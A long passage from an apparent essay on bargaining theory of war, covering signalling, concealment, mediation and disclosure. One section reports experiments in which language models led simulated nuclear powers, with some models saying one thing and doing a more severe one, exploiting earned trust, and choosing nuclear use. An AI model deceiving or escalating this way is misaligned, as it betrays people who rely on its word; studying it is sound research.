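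If B cannot send a signal, even an unresolved A seizes the province, because B will probably give way. Only a resolved B fights, so the risk of war is 10 percent.

Now suppose B can mobilize at a cost of 25. An unresolved B that mobilized could scare off an unresolved A, but a resolved A would attack anyway and B would then give in. The expected gain from bluffing is 0.8 × 30 = 24, less than the cost, so an unresolved B doesn't mobilize. A resolved B gains much more by keeping the province, so it mobilizes. An unresolved A sees the mobilization and holds back. War breaks out only if both sides are resolved, which happens 2 percent of the time.

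Suppose instead that B can publicly vow to defend the province, and that breaking the vow would lower its payoff by more than 5. Even an unresolved B would then rather fight than give way. Both kinds of B make the vow, and an unresolved A leaves them alone. But a resolved A attacks, and B now always fights back, so the risk of war is 20 percent.

| B's signal | Risk of war | What B can expect on average |
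|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3.0 |
| Mobilization costing 25 | 2% | 6.1 |
| Public vow | 20% | 29.3 |

The vow is by far the best choice for B, but it doubles the risk of war. Both resolved and unresolved Bs make it, so A learns nothing from it about which kind it faces. The vow works by changing what an unresolved B will do, and sometimes that B ends up in a war it would otherwise have avoided. The 1997 paper reaches the same ranking in a fuller model, where leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war. Whether a vow is more dangerous than silence depends on the numbers assumed. If half of all Bs were resolved, vows would reduce the risk from 50 percent to 20 percent.

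A side can also show its resolve by doing something that might start a war. Resolved states fear war less, so unresolved states are less likely to copy them. This is why Fearon thought that costly signals would not in general remove the risk of war and might even increase it. A rational state may choose a real risk of a war that neither side wants because a safer gesture would not convince the other side.

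The most extreme signal is war itself. Some writers explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam as attempts to protect a reputation for being willing to fight. Fearon applies the same reasoning to small nations that fight much larger ones with little hope of winning, such as the Finns against the Soviet Union or the Chechens against Russia, since their resistance may deter others from trying to subdue them. War can also signal strength. A rising state may seek a war to prove that it is more powerful than others realize, and a state that seems to be in decline may fight to prove that it is not.

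### Whether voters punish empty threats

The vow in the example works only if someone punishes B for breaking it. An earlier article by Fearon, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), proposed that voters and political rivals punish a leader who publicly threatens an opponent and then backs down. Political scientists call the leader's loss an audience cost. If democratic leaders are easier to punish, their threats should be more believable than those of autocrats. This argument drops the assumption that a state acts as a single player. A leader who could not lose office would have to make threats believable through an international reputation, expensive mobilization or limited fighting.

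Historical research has found little support for this idea. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) examined American crises and concluded that leaders usually avoid threats that would commit them unambiguously, because they want to keep their options open. They also argued that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said earlier. In *Audience Costs* (2012), the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that the mechanism was decisive in any of them.

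Historical cases are hard to interpret because leaders who know that voters will punish an empty threat will seldom make one. The punishment will then rarely appear in the record, even if leaders strongly fear it. Survey experiments avoid this problem. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz asked Americans about a fictional president responding to one country's invasion of another. Respondents disapproved more of a president who threatened to send troops and then did not than of one who stayed out from the start. Kertzer and Brutger's *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) found that some of this disapproval was for threatening force at all, so the penalty for inconsistency is smaller than this comparison suggests.

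These experiments are strong evidence that some voters dislike empty threats. They do not show that this dislike decided real crises, which Trachtenberg doubted. For it to do so, a leader must expect voters to punish an empty threat severely, and the foreign opponent must know that the leader expects this. Surveys of voters do not measure what leaders expect or what their opponents know.

### When hiding strength pays

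So far B has wanted to seem stronger or more resolved than it is. But a state that reveals its strength gives its opponent a chance to prepare. Japan faced this problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Most historians who have studied the case think Japan would have compromised if Russia had, so Japan stood to gain by correcting Russia's low opinion of its army. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its troops. If Japan had offered convincing evidence, such as its plan for winning, the plan would have been less likely to work.

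*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) starts from a more puzzling case, China's intervention in the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, American-led United Nations forces had defeated the North Korean invasion of South Korea and were deciding whether to continue into the North. China wanted to stop them, yet it made no visible preparations for war and sent its warnings through a diplomatic channel the Americans were known to distrust. Washington concluded that China was unlikely to intervene in earnest. In late November the American command believed it faced no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers", against more than 440,000 troops of its own. China had moved over 300,000 soldiers into Korea, who marched at night along mountain roads and had orders to stand still by day if aircraft appeared. Their attack defeated the American offensive.

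The Americans had reasoned correctly by the logic of costly signals. If China was serious about fighting, it should have shown its army, which might have stopped the Americans without a war. Surprise was a great advantage once the fighting began, but that explains the secrecy only if China preferred fighting the Americans to deterring them, which Slantchev doubts. Historians disagree, and some think China wanted the war.

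Slantchev explains that a strong side gains by seeming strong during negotiations, but if the talks fail, it gains by having seemed weak, because an opponent that expects an easy war prepares less for it. Earlier models left out these opposing incentives because they fixed the odds of victory in advance. In his model, the side with private information makes a demand, and the other accepts it or goes to war. If the other side chooses war, it can also buy extra forces, which are worth the price only against a strong enemy.

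In an illustrative example, side B makes a demand of side A. A strong B wins a war with probability 0.7 if A does not pay for extra forces and 0.5 if it does. A weak B wins with probability 0.4 or 0.35, respectively. The extra forces cost A 0.1, and war costs each side another 0.1. Because the forces raise A's chance of winning by 0.2 against a strong B but by only 0.05 against a weak one, A pays for them if it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that B is strong.

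A strong B can make a bold demand that reveals its strength, or a modest one like a weak B's. A would concede at most 0.7 if it were sure that B is strong, and at most 0.5 if it were sure that B is weak.

| Strong B's demand | If A accepts | If A refuses and they fight |
|---|---|---|
| Bold (0.7) | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Modest (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If A were equally likely to refuse either demand, the smaller one would be better for B whenever the chance of refusal was above one half. In Slantchev's full solution, A knows that B may be pretending, but a strong side still sometimes copies the smaller demand of a weak one, because surprise on the battlefield makes up for what it loses in the negotiation.

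The absence of a costly signal is therefore poor evidence of weakness. The strong side may also prefer to leave the uncertainty in place, even though it is the only side with a reason to clear it up. Slantchev suggests that democracies might be at a serious disadvantage in crises because they find it hard to conceal their resolve, which is nearly the reverse of what the audience-cost argument implies.

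Whether a side should exaggerate or conceal its strength depends mainly on what its opponent can do with the information. Exaggeration is useful when the opponent is likely to respond by making a concession or not starting a dispute. If the opponent could instead arm, attack first or find a defense against a particular weapon or plan, the side does better to conceal. Concealment can also help a side avoid looking like the aggressor, as it did for Bethmann. Capabilities that work only by surprise are the hardest to bargain with, since B cannot demonstrate them without losing some of their value. A state with several opponents may want to exaggerate and conceal at the same time, as Iraq arguably did when it stayed ambiguous about its weapons before 2003.

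### Whether a better procedure could remove the risk

Even if talk is easy to fake and signals are dangerous, a different way of negotiating might still get both sides to reveal the truth. Fey and Ramsay's results show the limits of what any negotiating procedure can achieve. The results assume only that agreements are voluntary, meaning that neither side has to accept terms worse than what it expects from war. Each side judges this after seeing the terms and learning whatever they reveal about its opponent.

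Fey and Ramsay illustrate the revelation principle, the theorem behind these results, with a short crisis. One country challenges another, the second gives way or resists, and if it resists, the first backs down or fights. Suppose the first always challenges but fights only if its cost of war is low, and the second resists only if its own cost is low. Now suppose each country instead reports a high or low cost on a form, and the reports determine the outcome. If both report low costs, they fight. If only the second reports a low cost, the first backs down. If the second reports a high cost, it gives way. Neither country gains by lying on the form, because a lie only brings the outcome it could have had in the original crisis by acting as if it had the other cost.

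When resolve is hidden, some procedures avoid war altogether, as the mediator's equal split did earlier, but a side can profit from its resolve only if there is some risk of war. If war never happens, a resolved side and an unresolved one must expect the same share, because otherwise the one expecting less would imitate the one expecting more. When the costs of war can be as low as zero, that share must equal the side's chance of winning. Under every procedure, including those that risk war, a more resolved side expects at least as much as a less resolved one and is at least as likely to end up fighting.

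Fey and Ramsay illustrate this kind of uncertainty with the 1930s, when Britain was fairly well informed about German armaments but did not know how far Hitler would go. They contrast it with the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. After the 1967 war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight, but they did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

Peace is harder to guarantee when strength is hidden, as in 1973. Whether it can be guaranteed depends partly on each side's chance of winning with the strongest army it might have, against the range of opponents it might face. If the two sides' chances add up to more than 1 plus the combined costs of war, no voluntary procedure can always avoid war. For example, if each side at its strongest would have a 65 percent chance and war costs each side 0.1, the chances add up to 1.3, which is more than 1.2, so some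 risk of war must remain. If war cost each side 0.15, a suitable procedure could just remove that risk.

A 2007 draft of Fey and Ramsay's paper includes a third case, which the published version leaves out. In this case, each side knows only its own value for war, and the two values add up to less than 1. If all such pairs of values are equally likely, no procedure can always prevent war. To make honesty worthwhile, it would have to give each side two-thirds of the prize on average, which adds up to more than the whole prize. The best procedure prevents the most destructive wars but allows the less destructive ones.

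### What a mediator can add

In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) studied how far a mediator could reduce the risk of war when it cannot be removed. They compared a mediator, who can only recommend a decision, with an arbitrator, who can enforce one. They found that a mediator can make war just as unlikely as an arbitrator can, provided that each side reports its strength to the mediator in private and the mediator controls how much the other side learns. This matters because no one can reliably enforce decisions on sovereign states.

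For example, suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, and war destroys a fifth of the prize. If two equally strong sides fight, each can expect 0.4 of the prize. A strong side that fights a weak one can expect 0.64. A strong side that doesn't know whether its opponent is strong or weak therefore expects 0.52 from war, and would refuse an equal split. A proposal to divide the prize in half would fail whenever at least one side was strong, which is three times in four.

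The mediator first asks each side privately how strong it is. If both are weak, it proposes an equal split. If one is strong and the other weak, it usually proposes 0.64 for the strong side, just enough to keep it from fighting, but about 31 percent of the time it proposes an equal split. If both are strong, it proposes an equal split three times in seven and otherwise gives up, which leads to war.

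A strong side that hears a proposal of half each does not know whether its opponent is strong or weak. Given how often the mediator makes this proposal in each case, the strong side can expect exactly 0.5 from fighting, so it has no reason to refuse. If it knew that its opponent was weak, it would fight. Weak sides stay honest because the mediator is willing to give up, so a weak side that claimed to be strong would risk war with a strong opponent. The overall risk of war falls to one in seven.

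Direct talks cannot always do as well as mediation, because a weak side that admits its weakness to its opponent gives up any hope of an equal split. Hörner and colleagues compared mediation with simple forms of direct communication, in which the two sides speak at the same time. Mediation led to less war when conflict was very costly or the uncertainty was large, and it never did worse. They see this as a possible reason why shuttle diplomacy is popular. In shuttle diplomacy, a mediator meets each side separately, as Henry Kissinger did in the Middle East in the 1970s. Fey and Ramsay had found no such advantage in their work on shuttle diplomacy. Hörner and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of private information in each model, which was about the cost of war in Fey and Ramsay's model and the chance of winning in their own.

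The hard part of the scheme is for the mediator to keep the promise to give up. When both sides are strong, each would accept half if it knew the other was strong, and by then the mediator knows that both are. A mediator who wants peace will be tempted to make one more proposal. If the two sides expect that, a weak side has less reason to admit that it is weak, and Hörner and colleagues accept that mediation may then work no better than direct talks.

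## How well private information explains wars and experiments

The models so far explain how hidden strength or resolve could lead rational opponents to war. Much of the field now sees war as a failure of bargaining rather than a pursuit of victory, a change that Lake and Wan (2025) describe in *Paradigm Shift*. How often private information causes real wars is a separate question, and it is hard to answer because researchers have to work out what each side knew and what it was hiding.

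### The Iraq war of 2003

Before the American-led invasion of March 2003, Saddam Hussein's government knew whether it had chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and the United States did not. Iraq had spent years confusing and obstructing weapons inspectors. After the invasion, search teams found no stockpiles. This looks like Fearon's mechanism, because Iraq kept its true capability unclear and ended up in a war it could have avoided.

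Iraq had reason to leave others unsure whether it had weapons of mass destruction. It had fought Iran for most of the 1980s, and proof that it had no such weapons could have encouraged Iran or Saddam's enemies at home. Saddam also had some grounds for doubting American resolve, because Iraq had repeatedly broken the terms that ended the 1991 Gulf War and the United States had responded with occasional air strikes.

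But Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, concluded that private information was not an important obstacle to a deal. He agreed with bargaining theory that the war grew out of strategic interaction between the two governments, but argued that Washington and Baghdad were each responsible for their own misjudgments because both had deluded themselves. Disclosure might therefore have achieved less, since a government that has talked itself into a belief may dismiss evidence that would inform one that only lacked the facts.

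Lake thought the commitment problem was real and gave two reasons why the two sides could not solve it. The Bush administration already believed that Saddam was uniquely evil, and Saddam could not send an accurate signal to one audience without the others seeing it. Lake placed both reasons outside existing bargaining theory, but the second seems easy enough to include. If staying ambiguous helps Iraq against Iran, Iraq will disclose only if it gains more from the United States than it loses against Iran.

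Lake also faulted the theory for ignoring domestic interest groups and the cost of governing a country after defeating it. In the take-it-or-leave-it game, A knows its own cost of war, but suppose it believes the cost is 0.1 when it is really 0.3. In the earlier example with hidden resolve, A would then demand 0.65 and accept a 37.5 percent risk of war. With the correct figure, it would demand 0.55 and accept a 12.5 percent risk. A's mistake about its own cost triples the risk of war, even though B's private information is the same in both cases.

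In *Debs Monteiro v Lake debate on Iraq War*, Debs and Monteiro reject the view that misperception caused the war. They argue that a strictly rationalist theory, which connects war to shifts in power and to uncertainty, can account for it. The general idea is plausible because a state that would never attack on suspicion gives its opponent a reason to arm in secret, so a rational state may sometimes attack an opponent that turns out to have no weapons. But even if rational governments could have fought this war for those reasons, these two governments may have fought it for others. Only the historical record can settle Lake's claim, which is about what leaders in Washington and Baghdad believed.

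### Whether uncertainty about strength predicts conflict

Statistical studies can compare many pairs of states, but no public dataset records what governments successfully hid. In *Information, Power, and War*, Reed (2003) therefore used the observable balance of capabilities between two states. His game was the same kind as Fearon's, except that, as Fey and Ramsay point out, the uncertainty was about the odds of victory rather than the costs of war. Reed argued that states know least about each other's reservation values when they are about equally strong, and he found statistically that militarized conflict becomes more likely as two states approach parity.

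Parity might matter because the same percentage error in estimating an opponent's forces has a larger effect on a side's estimated chance of winning when the forces are even. Suppose a side's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' total forces, and B's actual forces could be up to 20 percent above or below A's estimate. If A has 100 units and believes B has 100, A's chance of winning is between 0.45 and 0.56, a spread of about 0.10. If A believes B has only 10 units, its chance is between 0.89 and 0.93, a spread of about 0.03. With combined costs of war of 0.05, and every chance in the range equally likely, the rule from the earlier example gives a risk of war of about one half in the first case and zero in the second.

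Reed's result fits this reasoning, but it does not isolate the effect of private information. Two states can agree that each has an even chance of winning, in which case neither has private information about the odds. In the earlier formulas, the risk of war depends on the spread of A's estimates and the costs of war, and an even balance has no effect of its own. Parity may also arise because one state is overtaking another, which could cause war through the commitment problem even if both were fully informed.

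The finding itself is also in dispute. Chicago Policy Review's *Power Parity* describes what was until recently a consensus that evenly matched states are more inclined to fight, and introduces later work under a title that calls war unlikely under uncertainty. When nobody can tell who would win, a cautious government may accept a worse settlement rather than risk everything it has. Uncertainty about who will win can therefore make war less likely, even though secrets about strength can make it more likely, and a measure based on parity mixes the two effects.

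Capabilities are also not always hard to reveal. Lindsey (2015) argues in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that soldiers and leaders have found many ways to prove what they had without giving up much. In 1887, during difficult negotiations with Russia, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria, and Russia accepted his terms. If proof is often this easy, hidden capability becomes a weaker explanation for war. But Bismarck could reveal the treaty without weakening the alliance, whereas a plan for a surprise attack loses its force once the opponent knows about it, as Japan's position in 1904 illustrated.

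States may also create the uncertainty themselves. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* models two states that start with no private information and invest in their armed forces before a crisis. Each has an incentive to keep the other unsure how much it has bought, even though this creates a risk of war. If state A were certain that state B had armed heavily, A would make large concessions, and B could then save money by secretly arming less. Once A realized this, it could no longer be certain. On this account, uncertainty depends on what states choose to hide, so counting visible forces is a poor way to measure it.

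### Private information in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides who knows what, which removes the main difficulty in Reed's study. The political scientist Kai Quek's thesis, *Rationalist Causes of War* (2013), combined randomized experiments of this kind with a study of wars in East Asia. In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015), he separated the effects of private information from those of the commitment problem. The commitment problem made participants fight much more often, but private information made no significant difference when power was shifting between the two sides.

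This result is a problem for the view that private information is the main cause of war, but the setting limits how far it generalizes. If one side is about to become stronger, the other already has a reason to fight now, and private information may add little to that. Fearon's game with hidden resolve has no shift in power, so we can't infer from this result how people would behave in it. The difference was not statistically significant, but there may still be an effect too small for the experiment to detect.

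Quek's laboratory method is a fair way to test the models' logic, even though participants stand to lose a few dollars and leaders may lose a country. The models' predictions depend on how the payoffs compare with each other, and an experimenter can reproduce those comparisons with small sums. The laboratory is less useful for learning how frightened or angry leaders reason.

### Language models as national leaders

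Researchers have recently replaced human participants with large language models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

On every turn, each model assessed its opponent's credibility, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides acted at the same time, and neither saw the other's announcement until the next turn. An announcement therefore came too late to warn the opponent about the current move and could only build or damage the model's reputation.

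Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72 to 75 percent of the time, while Gemini did so 50 percent of the time. Opponents rated the recent announcements of Claude and GPT-5.2 as highly credible about half the time, but Gemini's only 21 percent of the time. They rated Gemini's as not credible another 21 percent of the time, compared with 8 or 9 percent for the other two.

Claude's mismatches changed as the crisis became more serious:

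| Severity of Claude's action | As announced | Milder than announced | More severe than announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Claude seldom bluffed in the usual sense of threatening more than it went on to do. At the higher levels of severity, it mostly did more than it had announced, much as a strong side in Slantchev's model hides its strength to keep the advantage of surprise. Payne reads this as a strategy of earning trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later. But some of the pattern comes from sorting turns by the severity of the action, because the most severe actions leave little room for an even more severe announcement.

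In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it, but its reputation for honesty did not keep it from losing all four of those games against other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight. In one of these, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of not following through and predicted a conventional attack on the final turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 was deliberately exploiting its reputation or simply reacting to the deadline.

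Threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, which included posturing as well as use. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing.

The rules explain some of this. Territory went to whichever side escalated further, and a game ended in victory, surrender, mutual destruction or at a turn limit. The two sides could not end it by agreeing on a division. The simulation therefore provides some evidence about how these models deceive and judge each other, but it cannot test whether private information keeps opponents from a deal that both prefer to war.

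Payne also concludes that high credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict, but this rests on very few games. Two copies of Claude, which trusted each other's signals, reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and their game ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also trusted each other, but they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. Accidents in the simulation also make the credibility ratings less reliable. The simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level move with a more severe one and told only the side that had made it, so an opponent could mistake the accident for a broken promise. Such accidents happened in 86 percent of games.

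### How far to trust the simulations

With so few games, it matters whether a model would make the same choice twice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight models, using 151 scenarios written by experts. Varying the country and wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 percent of its answers, the lowest share, and Zhipu's GLM did so in 23 percent, the highest. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea.

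These were single questions rather than extended games, and some inconsistency is expected because the models' word choice is partly random. But if a model often answers the same question differently, one game per scenario between two models is weak evidence of a lasting strategic character. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistical confidence in all his findings.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran more games with much simpler rules, 80 under each of four conditions. Two models, drawn from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. The best outcome for a model was attacking a peaceful opponent, followed by mutual peace, then mutual attack, and finally being attacked while peaceful.

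| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players, exactly 10 rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can exchange messages | 42.5% |

The last row does not contradict Fearon's result that cheap talk changes nothing, even though the messages were not binding. Fearon's result concerns a side that hides its resolve or strength. In Chupilkin's game, both players know the payoffs, and each is unsure only of what the other will do.

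The messages may not have caused the drop in war from 65 to 42.5 percent. Players could read each other's messages only from the second round onward, and the reported averages imply that all but one of the 34 wars in the message condition began in the first round. Almost all of the drop therefore occurred before anyone had read a message. Players may have held back because they expected to talk later, or simply because the instructions mentioned communication.

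None of these models had anything to lose, since a model whose simulated leader starts a nuclear war goes on to the next game unchanged. The models were also trained on a great deal of writing about the Cold War. Payne's two states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and he concedes that critics could fairly suspect the models of imitating that history. He replies that each model kept its own style whichever side it played, and that the three behaved very differently in the same scenarios. That is a good reason to doubt that the roles dictated the behavior, but the models could still be imitating different parts of their training data.

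A bigger limitation for understanding conflict between humans and AI is that the researchers assigned the models' goals. Goldstein's argument concerns AI systems that pursue their own goals against human opposition. A model told to defend a fictional country's territory may show that it can deceive, but its choices reveal little about what it would risk for its own goals, or whether it has anything it would fight for.

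### Why one dispute ends in war and another does not

Governments always have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. A critic can fairly ask how these constants could explain why one dispute ends in war and another in a settlement. Fearon anticipated this objection and called it correct. He replied that researchers must work out how private information can lead to war at all before they can use specific models to find the conditions under which it does.

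In his own model's example with hidden resolve, the risk of war falls as A's cost of fighting rises, even though B's secret stays the same. The same private information may therefore have very different consequences.

*War Is in the Error Term* (1999) takes the objection further. If uncertainty is necessary for war, the conditions that lead to war must also exist between states that stay at peace. If an outside observer could tell in advance which disputes would end in fighting, the states involved usually could too, and they would change their demands to avoid it. The title refers to the part of a statistical model that captures what the measured causes leave unexplained, which on this view includes the final step to war.

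That limits what the theory can predict, but the theory can still be tested. In a hundred disputes like the example with hidden resolve, the model predicts 37 or 38 wars, and far fewer if fighting becomes more costly. It cannot predict which disputes will end in war, because that depends on costs that only B knows. A historian who later reads B's archives may be able to explain a particular war that nobody could have foreseen. The more serious practical problem, which Reed faced, is that researchers rarely have a good measure of how uncertain the two sides were.

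### Leaders who do not revise their estimates

Fearon's second concern was that he knew of no clear historical case in which leaders took an opponent's stubbornness as a sign that their own side was less likely to win a war.

Fearon inferred that secrets about capability might be a less important source of disagreement than bounded rationality, people's limited ability to work through complex problems. He saw no conflict between this and his rationalist approach, which he thought might even lead researchers to give irrationality more weight.

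He relied on the cases he knew rather than a systematic search of the archives. His evidence also counts only against hidden capability as an explanation for war. If resolve is the main thing governments hide, we would expect leaders to change their minds regularly about an opponent's willingness to fight.

Iraq comes close to the missing case, because American officials drew a conclusion about capability from an opponent's stubbornness. They took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign that it had weapons to conceal. But the conclusion was wrong, and it made them more willing to go to war, while the leaders Fearon was looking for would have become more cautious. The mistake also fits Lake's account of governments that deceived themselves. If bounded rationality is a common cause of disagreement about strength, two opponents could share every military secret and still disagree about who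 would win.

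## What proof of strength or resolve does to the risk of war and to each side's share

Suppose the two opponents are as rational as the models assume, and B can prove what it says instead of relying on cheap talk or costly signals. It might admit inspectors, or show A a secret treaty, as Bismarck showed one to the Russian ambassador. Revealing information in a form the other side can check is called verifiable disclosure. B can still stay silent, but it cannot prove something false.

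### Proving resolve before A makes its demand

In the example with hidden resolve, each side has an even chance of winning, A's cost of war is 0.1, and B's could be anything from 0 to 0.4. Without disclosure, A demands 0.65, and B fights if its cost is below 0.15. Now suppose that in those cases B can prove its exact cost before A makes its demand. If its cost is 0.05, B expects 0.45 from war, so A demands 0.55 and B accepts.

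A must still decide what to demand from the Bs that prove nothing. It can infer that their costs lie between 0.15 and 0.4, so they would all accept a demand of 0.65. If A demanded slightly more, it would gain a little from each of these Bs that still accepted, and their costs cover an interval 0.25 wide. But it would lose 0.25 from each B that it drove to fight, because it would get 0.4 from war instead of 0.65 from a settlement. At 0.65 the gain and the loss balance, and above that the loss is larger, so A's best demand is still 0.65.

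| What B proves | Risk of war | A's expected share | B's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.5% | 0.556 | 0.378 |
| Its cost, if that is below 0.15 | 0 | 0.622 | 0.378 |
| Its cost, whatever it is | 0 | 0.700 | 0.300 |

Proof from the most resolved Bs is enough to prevent every war, but B gains nothing from it. The B whose cost of fighting is 0.05, for example, gets 0.45 with or without proof. A gains all of the 0.066 of the prize that fighting used to destroy on average. If the remaining Bs must also disclose their costs, this prevents no more wars, and A takes the 0.078 that B used to gain from its private information.

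Disclosure therefore prevents the war, but the side making the offer takes the gain. Every B disclosing is also an equilibrium if A responds to silence by assuming the highest possible cost and demanding 0.9. A silent B would then have to fight or accept no more than it would get from war, so it could not gain by staying silent.

Fearon noted that his argument parallels work on lawsuits, where a trial wastes money that both parties could save by settling. Shavell (1989), in *Sharing of Information Prior to Settlement or Litigation*, modeled plaintiffs who know better than the defendant what a court would award them. Those who expect more than a certain amount prove it, if they can, and settle for more than they would have got by staying silent. The others stay silent and also settle. The second row of the table has the same pattern, since the B with a cost of 0.05 settles for 0.45 and the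 silent Bs settle for 0.35. Shavell also examined legal discovery, which lets one party demand the other's evidence. The third row of the table shows the equivalent for war.

### Proof that leaves out the exact figure

B can do better by proving only a range for its cost than by proving the exact cost. Suppose B proves only that its cost is below 0.025 if it is, proves only that its cost is between 0.025 and 0.15 if it falls in that range, and otherwise stays silent. A's best demands in these three cases are 0.5, 0.525 and 0.65, and there is no war. If B's cost is 0.1, it now gets 0.475 instead of the 0.4 it would get by proving its exact cost. On average B gets 0.398 and A gets 0.602, so B receives part of what the two sides save by avoiding war.

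This is an equilibrium if A assumes the worst about a B that offers any other proof. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, show how many such equilibria there can be. They start from a result that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981, that people who can prove their private information end up revealing all of it. The result depends on somebody always wanting to stand out from those who stay silent. This condition fails when the other side can fit its offer exactly to what it learns. A buyer who proves how much she would pay gains nothing, because the seller will charge her that amount.

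Ali and colleagues find that in such cases silence, partial disclosure and full disclosure can all be equilibria. By disclosing voluntarily, B can match, or very nearly match, any result it could get by choosing in advance what A will learn. In the example, B's average share could therefore come as close as we like to 0.444. It can't go higher, because A can always ignore the evidence, demand 0.65 and expect 0.556.

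So even with perfect proof available, B's average share could be anywhere from 0.3 to just under 0.444, depending on what each side expects the other to do. Vague proof may also be hard to arrange, because an inspector who sees enough to confirm that B's cost is below 0.15 may well see the exact figure.

### When B makes the offer

In all these examples, A makes the demand. If B makes it instead, proof of B's resolve changes neither the risk of war nor the shares. War is worth 0.4 to A however much it would harm B, so B offers A 0.4 and keeps 0.6 whatever its resolve. A accepts, so there is no war even without proof.

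Proof of strength does matter, because A's value for war depends on how strong B is. In the earlier example with hidden strength, A's chance of winning lies between 0.3 and 0.8 and war costs each side 0.1. The strongest B can prove that A's chance is only 0.3, offer A 0.2 and keep 0.8. If it stayed silent, A would assume it was as strong as the average silent B and demand more. Once the strongest Bs have disclosed, those that remain silent are weaker on average, so the next strongest gain by disclosing too. This continues down to the very weakest, which have nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unraveling, and it is the reasoning behind the 1981 result.

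Everyone's strength is then known, and war disappears. B's average share is 0.55 and A's is 0.45. If A made the offer instead, with the same information, A would average 0.65 and B 0.35. The right to make the offer is therefore worth 0.2, the combined cost of the war they avoid. With equal bargaining power, the two sides would divide the bargaining range evenly, and each would get a share equal to its chance of winning.

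Bismarck's treaty fits this case. He was the one setting terms, and proof of his alliance gave Russia a reason to accept them.

### When the proof weakens the side that gives it

Unlike Bismarck's treaty, many military secrets lose some of their value once the opponent knows them. Let e be the amount by which B's chance of winning falls because of what its proof reveals, and let A make the demand again. For a B with cost c_B, in the example with hidden resolve:

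Value of staying silent and fighting = 0.5 − c_B

Value of the settlement A offers after seeing the proof = 0.5 − c_B − e

If B's cost of fighting is 0.1, it gets 0.4 by fighting. If e is 0.05, it gets only 0.35 by proving its resolve, because the proof weakens its position and A then demands 0.65. Whatever its cost, B gets less by proving its resolve than by fighting, so even the most resolute B stays silent and the 37.5 percent risk of war returns. Full disclosure is no longer an equilibrium either, because for any e above zero, B does better to stay silent and fight at full strength, however A interprets the silence.

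Peaceful settlements still exist. For the B with a cost of 0.1, the bargaining range runs from 0.4 to 0.6 before the proof and from 0.45 to 0.65 after it. If A took 0.55, both sides would do better than by fighting, whether or not B had disclosed. B would give its proof in exchange for that split, but it knows beforehand that A can get 0.65 once it has seen the proof.

B can tolerate some exposure if it makes the offer itself. The strongest B in the previous example keeps 0.8 − e if it proves its strength and expects 0.6 from war, so disclosure can be worthwhile for it only if e is below 0.2, the combined cost of the war.

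Japan had this problem in 1904 because its plan for beating Russia was also some of its best evidence of strength. According to Fearon, the Tsar and his advisers were not eager to fight either, because they thought a war in Asia would divert resources from more important places.

To win concessions from Russia, Japan would probably also have had to reveal what its spies had learned about Russian weaknesses in the region, and Russia could presumably then have started to correct them. Japan's chances also depended on timing. The chief of staff's estimate of even odds assumed an immediate attack, and the navy wanted two more weeks to improve its chances at sea. Japan could easily have lost more by revealing its information than it stood to gain in the negotiations.

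Britain, which had recently allied with Japan, knew much more than other European powers about how good the Japanese forces were. Japan could share its secrets, but it was difficult to share them with the one government that could use them against Japan.

### Revealing what a weapon can do but not how

The size of e depends on the secret. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long studied how states manage secret military capabilities during long peacetime rivalries. They found that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could be duplicated and if it is doubtful whether the opponent could find a countermeasure. Both conditions make e smaller, because a state with another way to do the same job loses less when the opponent learns of the first one, and an opponent that can't respond gains little from knowing.

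Peacetime also changes what a state can gain by displaying its strength. In a crisis, a state may need its military advantage within days. Green and Long argue that in a rivalry lasting decades, a display of strength may be worth losing some of that advantage. Allies and neutral governments also see the display, and they may prefer to side with the likely winner.

Their main case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. As Western tracking methods improved and the range of Soviet missiles grew, the Soviet Union countered by moving the submarines to protected waters near home, where its ships and land-based aircraft could defend them.

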